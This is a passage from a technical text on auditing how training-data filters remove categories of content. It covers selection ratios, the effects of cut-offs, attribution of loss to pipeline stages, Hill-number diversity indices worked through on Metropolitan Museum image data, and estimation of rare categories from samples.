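Web pages often aren't independent, because a filter may keep or drop nearly all of a website's pages together. As a result, 1,000 pages from ten sites may provide little more information than ten pages would. The adehabitatHS manual page *wi*, which describes a function that calculates selection ratios, lists the equivalent assumption in ecology, that animals choose independently. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws whole websites at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results form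 the interval. Stranisci and colleagues resampled whole documents in this way to measure how far their filters agreed about individual sentences.

Testing many categories also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a filter with no preferences would appear to favour or disfavour about 39 of the 780 social roles that Lucy and colleagues compared. Dividing the threshold by 780 would reduce these false alarms but miss many real losses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Stranisci and colleagues used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the filter had no preference) from smallest to largest. It then finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests, and reports every category up to that rank. With 1,000 categories, it would report at least 100 if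 the hundredth smallest p-value were 0.005. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the reported differences should be false.

Lists of the most and least favoured categories have the same weakness. If 780 roles had 1,000 pages each and a random tenth of all the pages were kept, the highest retention rate for any role would typically be about 13 percent and the lowest about 7 percent. When Wettig and colleagues sampled a tenth of the AboutMe pages by writing style, hackers and YouTubers were among the least retained roles, at 8 percent. That rate could easily be due to chance for a role with only 1,000 pages, but it would be a real loss for one with many thousands.

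### Why strict filters magnify small gaps

A strict filter can remove most of a category whose average score is only modestly lower than the pool's. Suppose the pool's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one small category's scores follow a curve of the same shape with an average that is lower by 1. A filter that keeps the top 10 percent of the pool has a cut-off 1.28 above the pool's average, which is 2.28 above the category's. Only 1.13 percent of the category scores that high, compared with 10 percent of an average category, so its data is about 9 times less likely to survive. If the filter keeps the top 1 percent, the same gap makes it about 23 times less likely.

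| Share the filter keeps | Cut-off | Retention rate of the lower-scoring category | Times less likely to survive | Times more likely to be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 61% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.13% | 8.9 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.044% | 23 | 1.01 |

The loss grows because the ratio between the heights of the two curves rises with the score. At a score of t, the average category's curve is exp(t + ½) times as high as the lower-scoring category's. That is 5.9 times as high at the cut-off for the top 10 percent and 17 times at the cut-off for the top 1 percent. Smaller gaps follow the same pattern. Compared with a category whose average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower, the average category is 1.6 times as likely to reach the top 10 percent and twice as likely to reach the top 1 percent.

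The loss depends on the spread of a category's scores as well as their average, so an auditor who compared only averages would miss the loss in a category whose average matches the pool's. For example, a category with an average score of 0 but a standard deviation of 0.7 has few very bad items and few very good ones. Its items are 3 times less likely than the rest of the pool to reach the top 10 percent and about 22 times less likely to reach the top 1 percent. At the top 1 percent, the loss is nearly as severe as the loss from an average lower by 1.

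Sampling by score limits the damage. Averaging QuRating's sampling weight at temperature τ, exp(s/τ), over a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1 gives

exp( μ/τ + 1/(2τ²) )

The second term is the same for both categories and cancels out. If their averages differ by 1, the lower-scoring category is exp(−1/τ) times as likely to survive, or 0.61 times at a temperature of 2. This assumes that the sample is a small fraction of the pool, since otherwise the draws would use up the highest-scoring documents. McDonald and colleagues, who use a similar exponential function to model how birds choose insects by size, need the same assumption. The approximation is already close when the sample is 10 percent of the pool, where the ratio is 0.62. Shrinking the sample further hardly changes the ratio, whereas under ranking the ratio would keep falling.

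QuRating's results fit this calculation fairly well. Wettig and colleagues selected a tenth of the AboutMe pages by writing style. Sampling at a temperature of 2 kept 7 percent of the pages about cars, and ranking kept 1 percent. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a retention rate of 7 percent under sampling would imply that the car pages' average score was about 0.75 below the pool's, and that ranking would keep about 2 percent of them.

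The last column of the table shows why a strict filter can look fair. When it removes 99 percent of everything, no category can be much more likely than average to be removed. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes the general pattern for health statistics. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between two groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. In an example from Amstat News' *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, 37 percent of one group and 20 percent of another fail a test. With a lower pass mark, 13 and 5 percent fail. The ratio of the failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.6, but the ratio of the pass rates moves closer to equality, from 0.79 to 0.92.

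Ratios from filters of different strictness are therefore not directly comparable. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that C4's blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents classified as African American English and 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English. The first group was 6.8 times as likely to be removed but 0.62 times as likely to survive. That survival ratio is about what sampling produced from a gap of 1 standard deviation, but on the bell-curve model, retention rates of 58 and 93.8 percent imply a gap of 1.3. A blocklist has no scores, so the implied gap is only a way to put the two filters on one scale, but it shows that a lenient filter can produce a mild ratio even when the gap is large.

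When a filter produces scores, the auditor can compare them directly. Deas and colleagues did this for African American Language and White Mainstream English texts from the same web corpus. They expressed each filter's scores in standard deviations and reversed the scale where lower scores were better, so that a higher score always meant a text was more likely to be kept.

### Separating a category from its page types

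A low retention rate shows that the filter removed much of a category, but not which features of the pages were responsible. As *Who's in and who's out?* acknowledges, images of one group may come from websites with better captions. Likewise, a region's pages may score poorly because many of them are short or are shop listings. Lucy and colleagues found that 29.2 percent of the Eastern Asian websites in their data belonged to a single low-scoring topic, product quality and equipment.

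Stratification separates these effects by comparing like with like. In this invented example, the region is too small to affect the overall figures.

| Page type | Share of the region's pages | Share of pages elsewhere | Region's retention rate | Retention rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop listings | 80% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Articles | 20% | 70% | 15% | 20% |
| All pages | 100% | 100% | 4.6% | 14.6% |

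The region's selection ratio is 4.6 / 14.6, or 0.32. If the filter had kept each type of page from the region at the rate it kept that type elsewhere, the region's retention rate would have been 5.6 percent (80 percent of 2 plus 20 percent of 20). The ratio therefore splits into two factors:

0.32 = (5.6 / 14.6) × (4.6 / 5.6) = 0.38 × 0.82

The factor of 0.38 comes from the region's many shop listings, and the factor of 0.82 from the filter's less favourable treatment of its articles. The region has lost about two-thirds of its share, and changing how the filter scores shop listings would recover more of its pages than correcting a bias against its articles.

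Wettig and colleagues used their topic and format taxonomies to divide the benefits of filtering in a similar way. They matched the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's classifier produces, but ignored its scores within each topic and format. Models trained on this data achieved up to 84 percent of the classifier's improvement, so much of that improvement came from favoring certain kinds of page, not from judging individual pages. The mix produced by DCLM's classifier accounted for much less of its improvement.

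The two taxonomies together have 576 combinations, so a category of 200 pages would leave most of them empty. Regression copes better with sparse data. A logistic regression for whether the filter kept each page could take the form

log( P(kept) / P(dropped) ) = a + b × category + c × log(length) + terms for topic and format

where "category" is 1 for pages in the category and 0 for the rest. Then exp(b) is how much belonging to the category multiplies the odds of survival, among pages of the same length, topic and format. This is close to a ratio of retention rates only if the filter keeps a small share. Halving the odds takes a retention rate of 10 percent down to 5.3 percent, but one of 50 percent only to 33 percent.

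Lucy and colleagues instead ran regressions on the scores and found that Asian sites still scored lowest on every language filter after they controlled for topic and length. This method doesn't depend on a particular cut-off, but it can miss a category that loses pages because its scores are bunched around the average.

An auditor should leave some variables out of the model. In the AboutMe data, regions with low English scores had more paragraphs that the language filters classed as non-English. Some of these were in other languages, but others were English text full of local names, which the filters had misclassified. An auditor who controlled for the number of "non-English" paragraphs would adjust away the filters' mistakes, and might conclude that they had treated the region fairly. The same applies to any feature that helps make the category distinct, such as the spelling of a dialect.

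### Finding the stage that caused the loss

A published dataset has usually passed through several filters. If the auditor counts each category after every stage, a category's overall selection ratio is the product of its ratios at the separate stages. Suppose a language filter keeps 80 percent of all pages but 40 percent of a dialect's. A set of rules then keeps half of both, and a quality score keeps 10 percent of the remaining pages but 8 percent of the dialect's. The overall ratio is

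0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI values of the stages can be added. On this scale, the language filter accounts for 76 percent of the dialect's loss and the quality score for 24 percent.

This division depends on the order of the stages. If the language filter and the quality score would each remove the same 600 of a dialect's 1,000 pages, whichever runs first appears to cause the whole loss, yet switching off only one would save none of those pages. To detect such overlap, the auditor has to run each filter on the full pool as well as in sequence. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone for this kind of comparison, and they note that real pipelines combine filters. The auditor can also average a stage's effect over every possible order, of which there are six for three stages. Economists call this average the stage's Shapley value.

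The direct test of a particular filter's effect is to rebuild the dataset without it. The comparison of dialects in C4, for example, used versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist. The auditor needs to rerun every stage after the removed filter, because a quality filter that keeps the top 10 percent of the documents it receives will have a different cut-off score if it receives more of them.

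Pipeline logs rarely record enough for this comparison. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how its developers prepared speech recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. Of 117,564 training recordings, they kept 92,287. They removed 12,164 for having no transcript, 11,159 for being too long, 1,913 for corrupted characters and 41 because the audio would not decode. These figures add up because the software assigned each removed recording only one reason, even if the recording failed several checks. The log therefore can't show how many recordings the developers would recover by relaxing the length limit. It also counts scripted and unscripted speech only among the recordings they kept, so readers can't calculate a retention rate for either.

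An audit can also miss a stage if its starting pool has already been filtered. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* compared captions only from images that the same predictor had already scored at 4.5 or more. Its PMI values therefore measure the loss from raising the cutoff from 4.5 to 6.5. To find the predictor's full effect, an auditor would have to add the PMI for the cut at 4.5.

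## Summarising the loss with diversity indices

An audit with thousands of categories produces thousands of selection ratios, too many for most readers to take in. A diversity index condenses the shares of all the categories into one number. The auditor can calculate and compare this number for the pool, the retained set and a random sample of the pool that is the same size as the retained set.

### Hill numbers

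Let p_i be category i's share of a dataset, which is N_i / N in the pool and n_i / n in the retained set. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = ( Σ p_i^q )^(1/(1−q))

where the sum covers every category with at least one item, and the auditor chooses q. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, related three measures that ecologists already used (the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index) to a single continuum. Each gives an effective number of species, and they differ only in how far they take the rarer species into account.

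A Hill number is the average rarity of the items in the dataset, and its order determines the kind of average. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) treats 1/p_i as the rarity of a species, so an item from a category with a 1 percent share has a rarity of 100.

| Order | Average of the rarities | Result | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | Number of categories | Richness |
| 1 | Geometric mean | exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i) | Exponential of Shannon entropy |
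| 2 | Harmonic mean | 1 / Σ p_i² | Inverse Simpson index |
| ∞ | Minimum | 1 / (largest p_i) | Berger–Parker index |

At order 1 the exponent 1/(1−q) divides by zero, so the table gives the formula's limit as q approaches 1. Rare categories matter less as the order rises because a few very large values raise an arithmetic mean a lot but barely affect a harmonic mean.

*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) illustrates this with two forests of 1,000 trees. Forest A has ten species of 100 trees each, and its Hill number is 10 at every order. Forest B has 900 trees of one species and 100 of another, with rarities of 1.11 and 10. The arithmetic mean of rarity over all the trees in Forest B is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, the number of species. The harmonic mean is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.2, so at order 2 Forest B is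 only slightly more diverse than a forest with one species.

The Hill number of order 2 is the reciprocal of Σ p_i², the probability that two items drawn at random with replacement belong to the same category. If that probability is 1 in 8, the Hill number is 8, and an auditor would have to draw eight pairs on average to find a match.

A dataset with n equally common categories has a Hill number of n for every order, which makes the Hill number an *effective number* of categories. *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (Tuomisto, 2017) likewise defines diversity as the number of equally abundant types that would produce the observed average share.

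A graph of D_q against q is a diversity profile. It is flat if all the categories are equally common and slopes downwards otherwise. Hill compared the order, q, to a choice of how far to look into a sample, "down to a certain depth among its rarities" (quoted in *Hill's Diversity Numbers*, a manual page for statistical software). The left end of the curve reflects rare species and the right end reflects how far the most common ones dominate (Golini, Ignaccolo and colleagues, 2023, *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles*). In Leinster's example, there are eight species of great ape but 99.99 percent of the individuals are human, so the profile starts at 8 and falls almost immediately to just above 1.

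Two profiles can cross, and which dataset is more diverse then depends on the order. Leinster calculates from published figures for marine life at 16 sites off Norway that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Someone who reports a single order can therefore choose, knowingly or not, the one that supports a preferred conclusion. An auditor should report at least orders 0, 1 and 2.

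### Why raw entropies mislead

Many papers on training data report Shannon entropy instead of its exponential. Jost's *Entropy and diversity* (2006) compares this to using a sphere's radius in place of its volume. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the species of a randomly chosen individual. When all species are equally common, it grows only with the logarithm of their number, so a community of 16 species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but their entropies are 4 and 3 bits.

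This matters most when someone wants to know what proportion of the diversity a filter removed. In an example that Leinster adapts from Jost, a plague kills off 90 percent of a million equally common species and leaves the others untouched. Shannon entropy falls by 17 percent. If a community of four equally common species loses one, entropy falls by 21 percent, so the smaller loss looks larger. The order 1 Hill number falls by 90 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

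Percentages of entropy can even support opposite conclusions about the same event. Leinster imagines an oil company that plans to destroy the wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. The islands share no species, and each has an effective number of 4, so the total is 64. The company's lawyers can argue that 83 percent of the entropy would survive, because it would fall only from log 64 to log 32. The environmentalists' lawyers can argue that 83 percent would be destroyed, because the threatened islands contain log 32 of the original log 64. With Hill numbers, both sides would get 50 percent, because the effective number would fall from 64 to 32.

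Jost also shows the problem in real data on 74 butterfly species in a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer of the forest (canopy or understory) as in the other. Yet dividing the average Gini–Simpson index (1 − Σ p_i²) of the two layers by the index of the whole forest gives 0.95, which suggests that the layers are nearly identical. The ratio is high because the index is always close to 1 in a diverse community. After conversion to effective numbers, the ratio is 0.59, not far above the 0.5 that two layers with no species in common would produce.

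An auditor can convert published indices to Hill numbers without the original data. The order 1 Hill number is e^H if the entropy H uses natural logarithms and 2^H if it uses base 2. The order 2 Hill number is 1 / (1 − G), where G is the Gini–Simpson index.

Even after conversion, the Hill number depends on how the auditor chose the categories. Splitting every category into two equal halves doubles the Hill number at every order. Ecologists want this property, but it means that values are comparable only if they use the same categories, so a value of 50 for topics can't be compared with a value of 80 for web domains.

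### The Met's collection before and after

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* lists, by department, how many of the Metropolitan Museum's 249,351 images reached scores of 6 and 6.5 on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The museum's collection is not a training pool, but readers can use these counts to check every step of the calculation.

In the table below, the fourth column shows how many images a random cut to 3,284 would keep on average, and the selection ratio is the third column divided by the fourth.

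| Department | Collection | Score 6 or more | Random cut | Selection ratio | Score 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 30 | 16.0 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 548 | 88 | 6.2 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 403 | 3.1 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 474 | 162 | 2.9 | 49 |
| Robert Lehman Collection | 2,273 | 41 | 30 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 865 | 11 | 11 | 0.97 | 1 |
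| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 435 | 802 | 0.54 | 13 |
| Musical Instruments | 2,498 | 3 | 33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 172 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Costume Institute | 8,124 | 7 | 107 | 0.07 | 0 |
| The Cloisters | 2,258 | 1 | 30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 497 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 2 | 96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 395 | 0.02 | 0 |
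| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 3 | 175 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 1 | 80 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 1 | 91 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| The Libraries | 107 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The diversity index of order 0 is the number of departments with at least one image. It falls from 19 in the collection to 17 at a score cutoff of 6 and 8 at a cutoff of 6.5.

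For order 1, the auditor multiplies each department's share by its natural logarithm. Drawings and Prints has a share of 0.244, and 0.244 × ln 0.244 is −0.344. The entropy is the sum of all 19 products with the sign changed, which is 2.39, and exp(2.39) gives 10.9 effective departments. The entropies at the two thresholds are 1.67 and 1.57, which give 5.3 and 4.8 effective departments.

For order 2, it is quickest to divide the square of the total by the sum of the squared counts:

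249,351² / 7,772,626,465 = 8.0

3,284² / 2,487,388 = 4.3

177² / 7,631 = 4.1

The next table compares these results with random cuts. The random cuts' values at orders 1 and 2 are approximate averages. They are slightly lower in the smaller cut because small samples tend to understate diversity.

| Dataset | Images | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 249,351 | 19 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
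| Score 6 or more | 3,284 | 17 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Random cut | 3,284 | 18.8 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Score 6.5 or more | 177 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Random cut | 177 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

At a cutoff score of 6, the number of departments barely changes, while the diversity indices of orders 1 and 2 fall by about half. The number of departments is misleading because a department with one image left counts as much as one with a thousand. Ten departments that make up 51 percent of the collection are all still counted after this cut, but they have only 52 images left between them.

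Raw indices would have made the change look smaller. At this threshold, Shannon entropy falls by 30 percent and the Gini–Simpson index by 12 percent, while the corresponding Hill numbers fall by 52 and 46 percent.

The results by department don't show that the predictor removes rare material. European Paintings makes up only 0.9 percent of the collection, but 21 percent of its images are kept, 16 times the overall rate. Greek and Roman Art, which makes up 12 percent, almost disappears. Together, the six smallest departments account for 4 percent of the collection but 16 percent of the images that score 6 or more, nearly all because of European Paintings. The diversity indices of orders 1 and 2 fall because several large departments almost vanish and a few others take their place. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that the predictor's preference for flat, figurative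 art may be part of the reason, since departments full of objects have low retention rates.

Grouping the same 177 images by artist also gives quite a different result. They come from 99 known artists, but Katsushika Hokusai made 32 of them and Utagawa Hiroshige made 23. This concentration reduces the effective number of artists at order 2 to about 18, counting each of the four unattributed images as a separate artist.

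### Which order registers the loss of a tail

The museum has only 19 departments, and most of them are not very rare. A forest is a better example of how the indices behave with a long tail. Golini and colleagues list 31,153 trees in a plot at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts, under 37 species names. Eastern hemlock and red maple account for 61 percent of the trees. The 18 rarest species account for 201 trees, or 0.6 percent, and three of them have only one tree each.

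Suppose a filter removed only those 18 species. The Hill number of order 0 would fall from 37 to 19, that of order 1 from 7.1 to 6.8, and that of order 2 from 4.6 to 4.5. An auditor who reported only order 2 would find almost no change, even though nearly half the species had disappeared.

Orders 1 and 2 detect a filter that nearly empties large categories, even if a few of their items survive, while order 0 detects the complete loss of small categories. None of the three reliably detects a filter that removes 95 percent of each rare category but leaves a few items in each, because the number of categories stays the same and the rare ones were too small to affect orders 1 and 2. To measure that loss, the auditor has to return to the retention rates, grouping categories of similar size if each has too few items by itself.

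### Changes that leave the index the same

A Hill number depends on the category shares but not on which category has which share. Suppose a pool of 10,000 texts contains 6,000 news stories, 3,000 works of fiction and 1,000 poems. A filter keeps 100 news stories, 300 works of fiction and 600 poems, so the shares change from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 10, 30 and 60 percent. The retention rate is 1.7 percent for news and 60 percent for poetry, but the Hill number of every order is unchanged.

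Plotting the whole profile doesn't help. Leinster proves that a profile contains all the information about the shares except which species each share belongs to. The same limitation applies in statistics, where the Hill formula gives the number of equally weighted samples that a set of unequally weighted ones is equivalent to. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, formally require that exchanging the weights of two samples not change the result. They also consider it a drawback that the formula ignores where the samples lie.

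In the museum data, for example, diversity of order 1 falls only from 5.3 to 4.8 between scores of 6 and 6.5, a change that could easily be due to chance in a set of 177 images. Over the same range, the American Wing's share rises from 14 to 28 percent and that of Photographs falls from 17 to 8 percent. These shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, but they nearly cancel out in the index.

The auditor therefore also needs a measure that compares the two datasets category by category. Leinster defines the diversity of one community relative to another as

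D(p‖r) = Π (p_i / r_i)^(p_i)

Here p_i is a category's share of the retained set, r_i is its share of the pool, and Π denotes the product of the terms. The fraction p_i / r_i is the selection ratio from the previous section, so the result is the geometric mean of the selection ratios over all retained items. Its logarithm is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which most statistical software can calculate.

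The relative diversity is 1 if the filter leaves every share unchanged. It can't exceed N / n, because the highest possible selection ratio is N / n, for a category whose items all survive. It reaches that maximum only if the filter keeps some categories whole and deletes the rest.

In the example with news and poetry, the relative diversity is 2.4, although the Hill numbers didn't change. For the museum images, it is 3.2 at a score threshold of 6 and 4.2 at 6.5, whereas random cuts would give about 1.00 and 1.05. Unlike the order 1 Hill number, relative diversity therefore shows that the stricter threshold moves the mix further from the collection's.

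Relative diversity also barely responds to losses in the tail. Removing the 18 rarest species from Harvard Forest would raise it only from 1 to 1.006. Exchanging p and r makes the measure too sensitive to lost categories, because it becomes infinite if even one category disappears, whether that category had one item or a million.

A diversity index also does not identify the categories that changed, so a list is needed to show them. The predictor gave scores of 6 or more to 1,240 images from Asian Art and 7 from Greek and Roman Art. If those counts were swapped, all the Hill numbers would stay the same. The relative diversity would change only from 3.20 to 3.23, because the two departments are about equally large in the collection.

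Such a list should include every category that disappeared or fell far below its expected count, along with the number of items a random cut would have kept. At a score of 6, the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania has no images left, while a random cut would have kept about 82. The Libraries also have none left, but they had 107 images in the collection, and about a quarter of random cuts would remove all of them. The two losses count equally in an index of lost departments, but readers can see from the list that only the first is evidence against the predictor.

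### Loss and replacement

When ecologists survey the same place twice, species may have arrived as well as disappeared. Baselga (2010), in *Partitioning the turnover and nestedness components of beta diversity*, separates the difference between two communities into replacement of some species by others and simple loss. Let a be the number of species found in both surveys, b the number found only in the first and c the number found only in the second. The total difference, known as the Sørensen dissimilarity, is

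(b + c) / (2a + b + c)

and the part due to replacement is

m / (a + m)

where m is the smaller of b and c. The remainder is due to loss (or to gain, if the second survey is the richer one).

For a filter, c is always zero, because the retained set is part of the pool and can't contain a category that the pool lacks. The replacement part is therefore zero too, and the total difference comes entirely from loss. For the museum, that difference is 2/36, or 0.06, at a score of 6 and 11/27, or 0.41, at 6.5.

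Measuring loss is simpler here than it usually is in ecology, because filtering adds no new categories. *Silent changes in taxonomic, functional and phylogenetic diversity of birds*, a study of a nature reserve in south China, had to separate replacement from loss between surveys in 2014 and 2022. *Correlated biodiversity change between plant and insect assemblages resurveyed after 80 years* counts gains and losses as a proportion of all the species found in either survey. Without gains, that proportion is the fraction of categories lost, which is 11 out of 19 for the museum at a score of 6.5.

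The split can also use the number of individuals instead of the presence or absence of species. Legendre (2019), in *A temporal beta‐diversity index to identify sites that have changed*, adds up the decreases across all species (B), the increases (C) and the part of each species' abundance that both surveys share (A), then calculates

(B + C) / (2A + B + C)

An auditor who put raw counts into this formula would learn nothing about the filter's preferences. Filtering can't add items to a category, so C is zero, A is the number of items kept and B is the number removed. The museum's result at a score of 6 would be 0.97, as it would for any other cut to 3,284 images, including a random one.

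The formula becomes informative if the auditor compares the retained set with the random cut instead of the pool. Among images with scores of 6 or more, five departments have a total of 2,073 more than a random cut would have given them, and the others have 2,073 fewer. The result is 0.63, so 63 percent of the retained images would have to come from different departments to restore the collection's mix. The five departments gain only relative to the random cut. European Paintings, for example, has 453 more images than in the random cut but 1,806 fewer than in the collection.

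Legendre designed the index to find sites that changed unusually between two surveys. In an experiment with insecticide in 12 artificial ponds, the index was between 0.41 and 0.46 for the four untreated ponds and 0.74 and 0.67 for the two with the highest dose. To test whether a difference is exceptional, the method shuffles each species' numbers among the sites thousands of times and recalculates the index. Only the two ponds with the highest dose stood out. An auditor could treat countries or monthly web crawls as the sites, using shares instead of counts, to find the parts of a data pool that a filter changed most. But the test detects only exceptional changes, so if the filter had damaged every country's data equally, none would stand out.

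Replacement becomes possible again when an auditor compares two filters that run on the same pool. Suppose each keeps 800 of 1,000 topics, with 700 in common. Both have an order 0 Hill number of 800, so comparing the totals would miss that each keeps 100 topics the other loses. The Sørensen dissimilarity between the two retained sets is 200/1,600, or 0.125, and all of it is due to replacement.

If an audit of a single filter finds a category only in the retained set, the auditor should look for an error or an extra processing step. A developer may have added or rewritten texts after filtering. Clustering the pool and the retained set separately can also make categories appear new, because the algorithm may draw different boundaries each time. If the auditor labelled only a sample of the pool, the category may have been too rare to appear in the sample.

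## Estimating rare categories from a sample

The museum's records cover every object, so its diversity can be calculated exactly. Nobody labels trillions of tokens that carefully. A small classifier can sort a whole corpus into two dozen topics, but an auditor who wants finer categories or human-checked labels has to work from a sample. A sample tends to miss rare categories, which are the ones that matter here. For example, a random sample of 1,000 trees from Harvard Forest would contain, on average, only six or seven trees from the 18 rarest species, so it would usually miss at least 11 of those species.

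If a category makes up a share p of the pool, a random sample of m documents includes at least one of its documents with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

A random sample of m documents has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from a category with frequency p when m is about 3/p. For a category that makes up one document in a million, the auditor would have to label three million documents to be reasonably sure of seeing it once. Measuring the category's retention rate takes far more. Even recognising a total loss requires 35 items from the category, and finding them would take a random sample of about 35 million documents.

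### How much of the pool a sample covers

A sample can't show which categories it has missed, but it does contain evidence of how much of the pool they make up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use this evidence while breaking codes in the Second World War. Let n be the number of documents in the sample, f_1 the number of categories that appear exactly once (singletons) and f_2 the number that appear exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of sample coverage, the share of the pool that belongs to categories already seen, is

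coverage = 1 − f_1 / n

To see why, imagine labelling the documents one at a time in random order. The last document introduces a new category only if that category is a singleton. Each of the n documents is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is f_1 / n, and the chance that the next document will belong to a new category is almost the same.

Suppose an auditor labels 10,000 documents and finds 800 categories, 120 of which appear only once. Coverage is 1 − 120/10,000, or 98.8 percent. The remaining 1.2 percent of the pool belongs to categories the auditor hasn't seen. In a pool of a billion documents, that is 12 million documents.

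*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses a slightly more accurate formula that also includes f_2, but the difference is negligible with 10,000 documents.

### A minimum for the number of categories

High coverage doesn't mean that the auditor has seen nearly all the categories. Anne Chao's estimator, Chao1, uses the same counts to put a lower bound on the total:

S + f_1² / (2·f_2)

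Here S is the number of categories in the sample. The example gives 800 + 120²/80 = 980, so the sample missed at least 180 categories, or 18 percent of the total.

*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) derives this bound from the Good–Turing method. Some categories that appear once in a sample of 10,000 documents are much rarer than one in 10,000 and appear only by chance. The method estimates the average share of categories that appear once as 2·f_2 / (n·f_1), which is one in 15,000 in the example. Categories that don't appear at all should be no more common than that on average. At one in 15,000 each, 180 categories would make up the missing 1.2 percent of the pool.

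Haegeman and colleagues get an upper estimate by assuming that each missing species has just one individual in the whole community. In a pool of a billion documents, the missing 1.2 percent would be 12 million categories of one document each. The sample is therefore consistent with any total from about 980 to about 12 million categories.

### What a sample can and cannot measure

More sophisticated statistics can't narrow this range without further assumptions about the tail. Haegeman and colleagues took a sample of 26,079 DNA sequences from bacteria in Brazilian soil, which contained 2,880 species, and constructed communities of 10,000, 100,000 and a million species that could each have produced it.

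All three fit because a very rare category almost never appears twice in a sample. Suppose 1 percent of a pool consists of 10,000 categories, each with a share of one in a million. A sample of 10,000 documents would contain about 100 documents from these categories, nearly all singletons. If the same 1 percent consisted of ten million categories, the sample would again contain about 100 singletons. The auditor can therefore estimate the total share of the very rare categories, but not how many there are.

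Estimates from samples can even rank two datasets in the wrong order. Haegeman and colleagues simulated three communities and drew samples of 20,000 individuals from each. The last two columns of the table below give the true Hill numbers.

| Community | True number of species | Species in the sample | Chao1 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 4,800 | 15,000 | 640 | 35 |
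| B | 200,000 | 2,400 | 8,300 | 100 | 11 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 690 | 1,800 | 15 | 4.5 |

Community C has the most species but the lowest Chao1 estimate, because a few species dominate it and most of the others are too rare to appear in the sample. If a filter turned a pool like C into a retained set like A, it would remove 95 percent of the categories, but the Chao1 estimate would rise about eightfold.

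The Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 give rare categories less weight, so samples can estimate them much better. Order 2 depends only on how often two random documents belong to the same category, and even a small sample contains many pairs. If X_i is the number of documents from category i in the sample, a nearly unbiased estimate is

D_2 = n(n − 1) / Σ X_i(X_i − 1)

Categories that appear only once in the sample add nothing to the sum. The formula also removes most of the bias that made a random subset of 177 museum images look slightly less diverse than the full collection.

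Haegeman and colleagues' upper and lower estimates of order 2 diversity are identical. They found that 100 individuals were enough to estimate this diversity well in a simulated community of a million species, but the most common species made up about 61 percent of all individuals. An evenly mixed pool needs a larger sample. With an effective number of 1,000 categories, only about five of the 4,950 pairs in a sample of 100 documents would share a category.

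Order 1 is less reliable because its upper estimate keeps rising slowly as the pool grows. In the 10,000-document example, going from 180 missing categories to 12 million multiplies the order 0 Hill number by about 12,000, raises order 1 by about 14 percent, and has almost no effect on order 2. Haegeman and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine real datasets from soil and seawater, and recommend orders 1 and 2 for comparing microbial communities.

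This result is awkward for an audit of the tail, because only one of the three orders reflects the loss of very rare categories, and that order can't be measured from a sample.

### Comparing samples of equal size or equal coverage

Leinster gives a simple example of the comparison problem. One survey finds 10 species among 50 individuals, and another finds 18 among 100. The second has more species, but it also covered twice as many individuals. The traditional solution is to rarefy the larger sample to the size of the smaller one, here 50 individuals.

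Samples of equal size aren't always equally complete, however. Suppose a pool has 1,000 equally common categories and a filter deletes half of them. A sample of 500 documents from the pool would contain about 394 categories, and a sample of 500 from the retained set about 316. The filter seems to have removed 20 percent of the categories when it actually removed 50 percent, because the first sample includes only 39 percent of the pool's categories while the second includes 63 percent of the retained set's.

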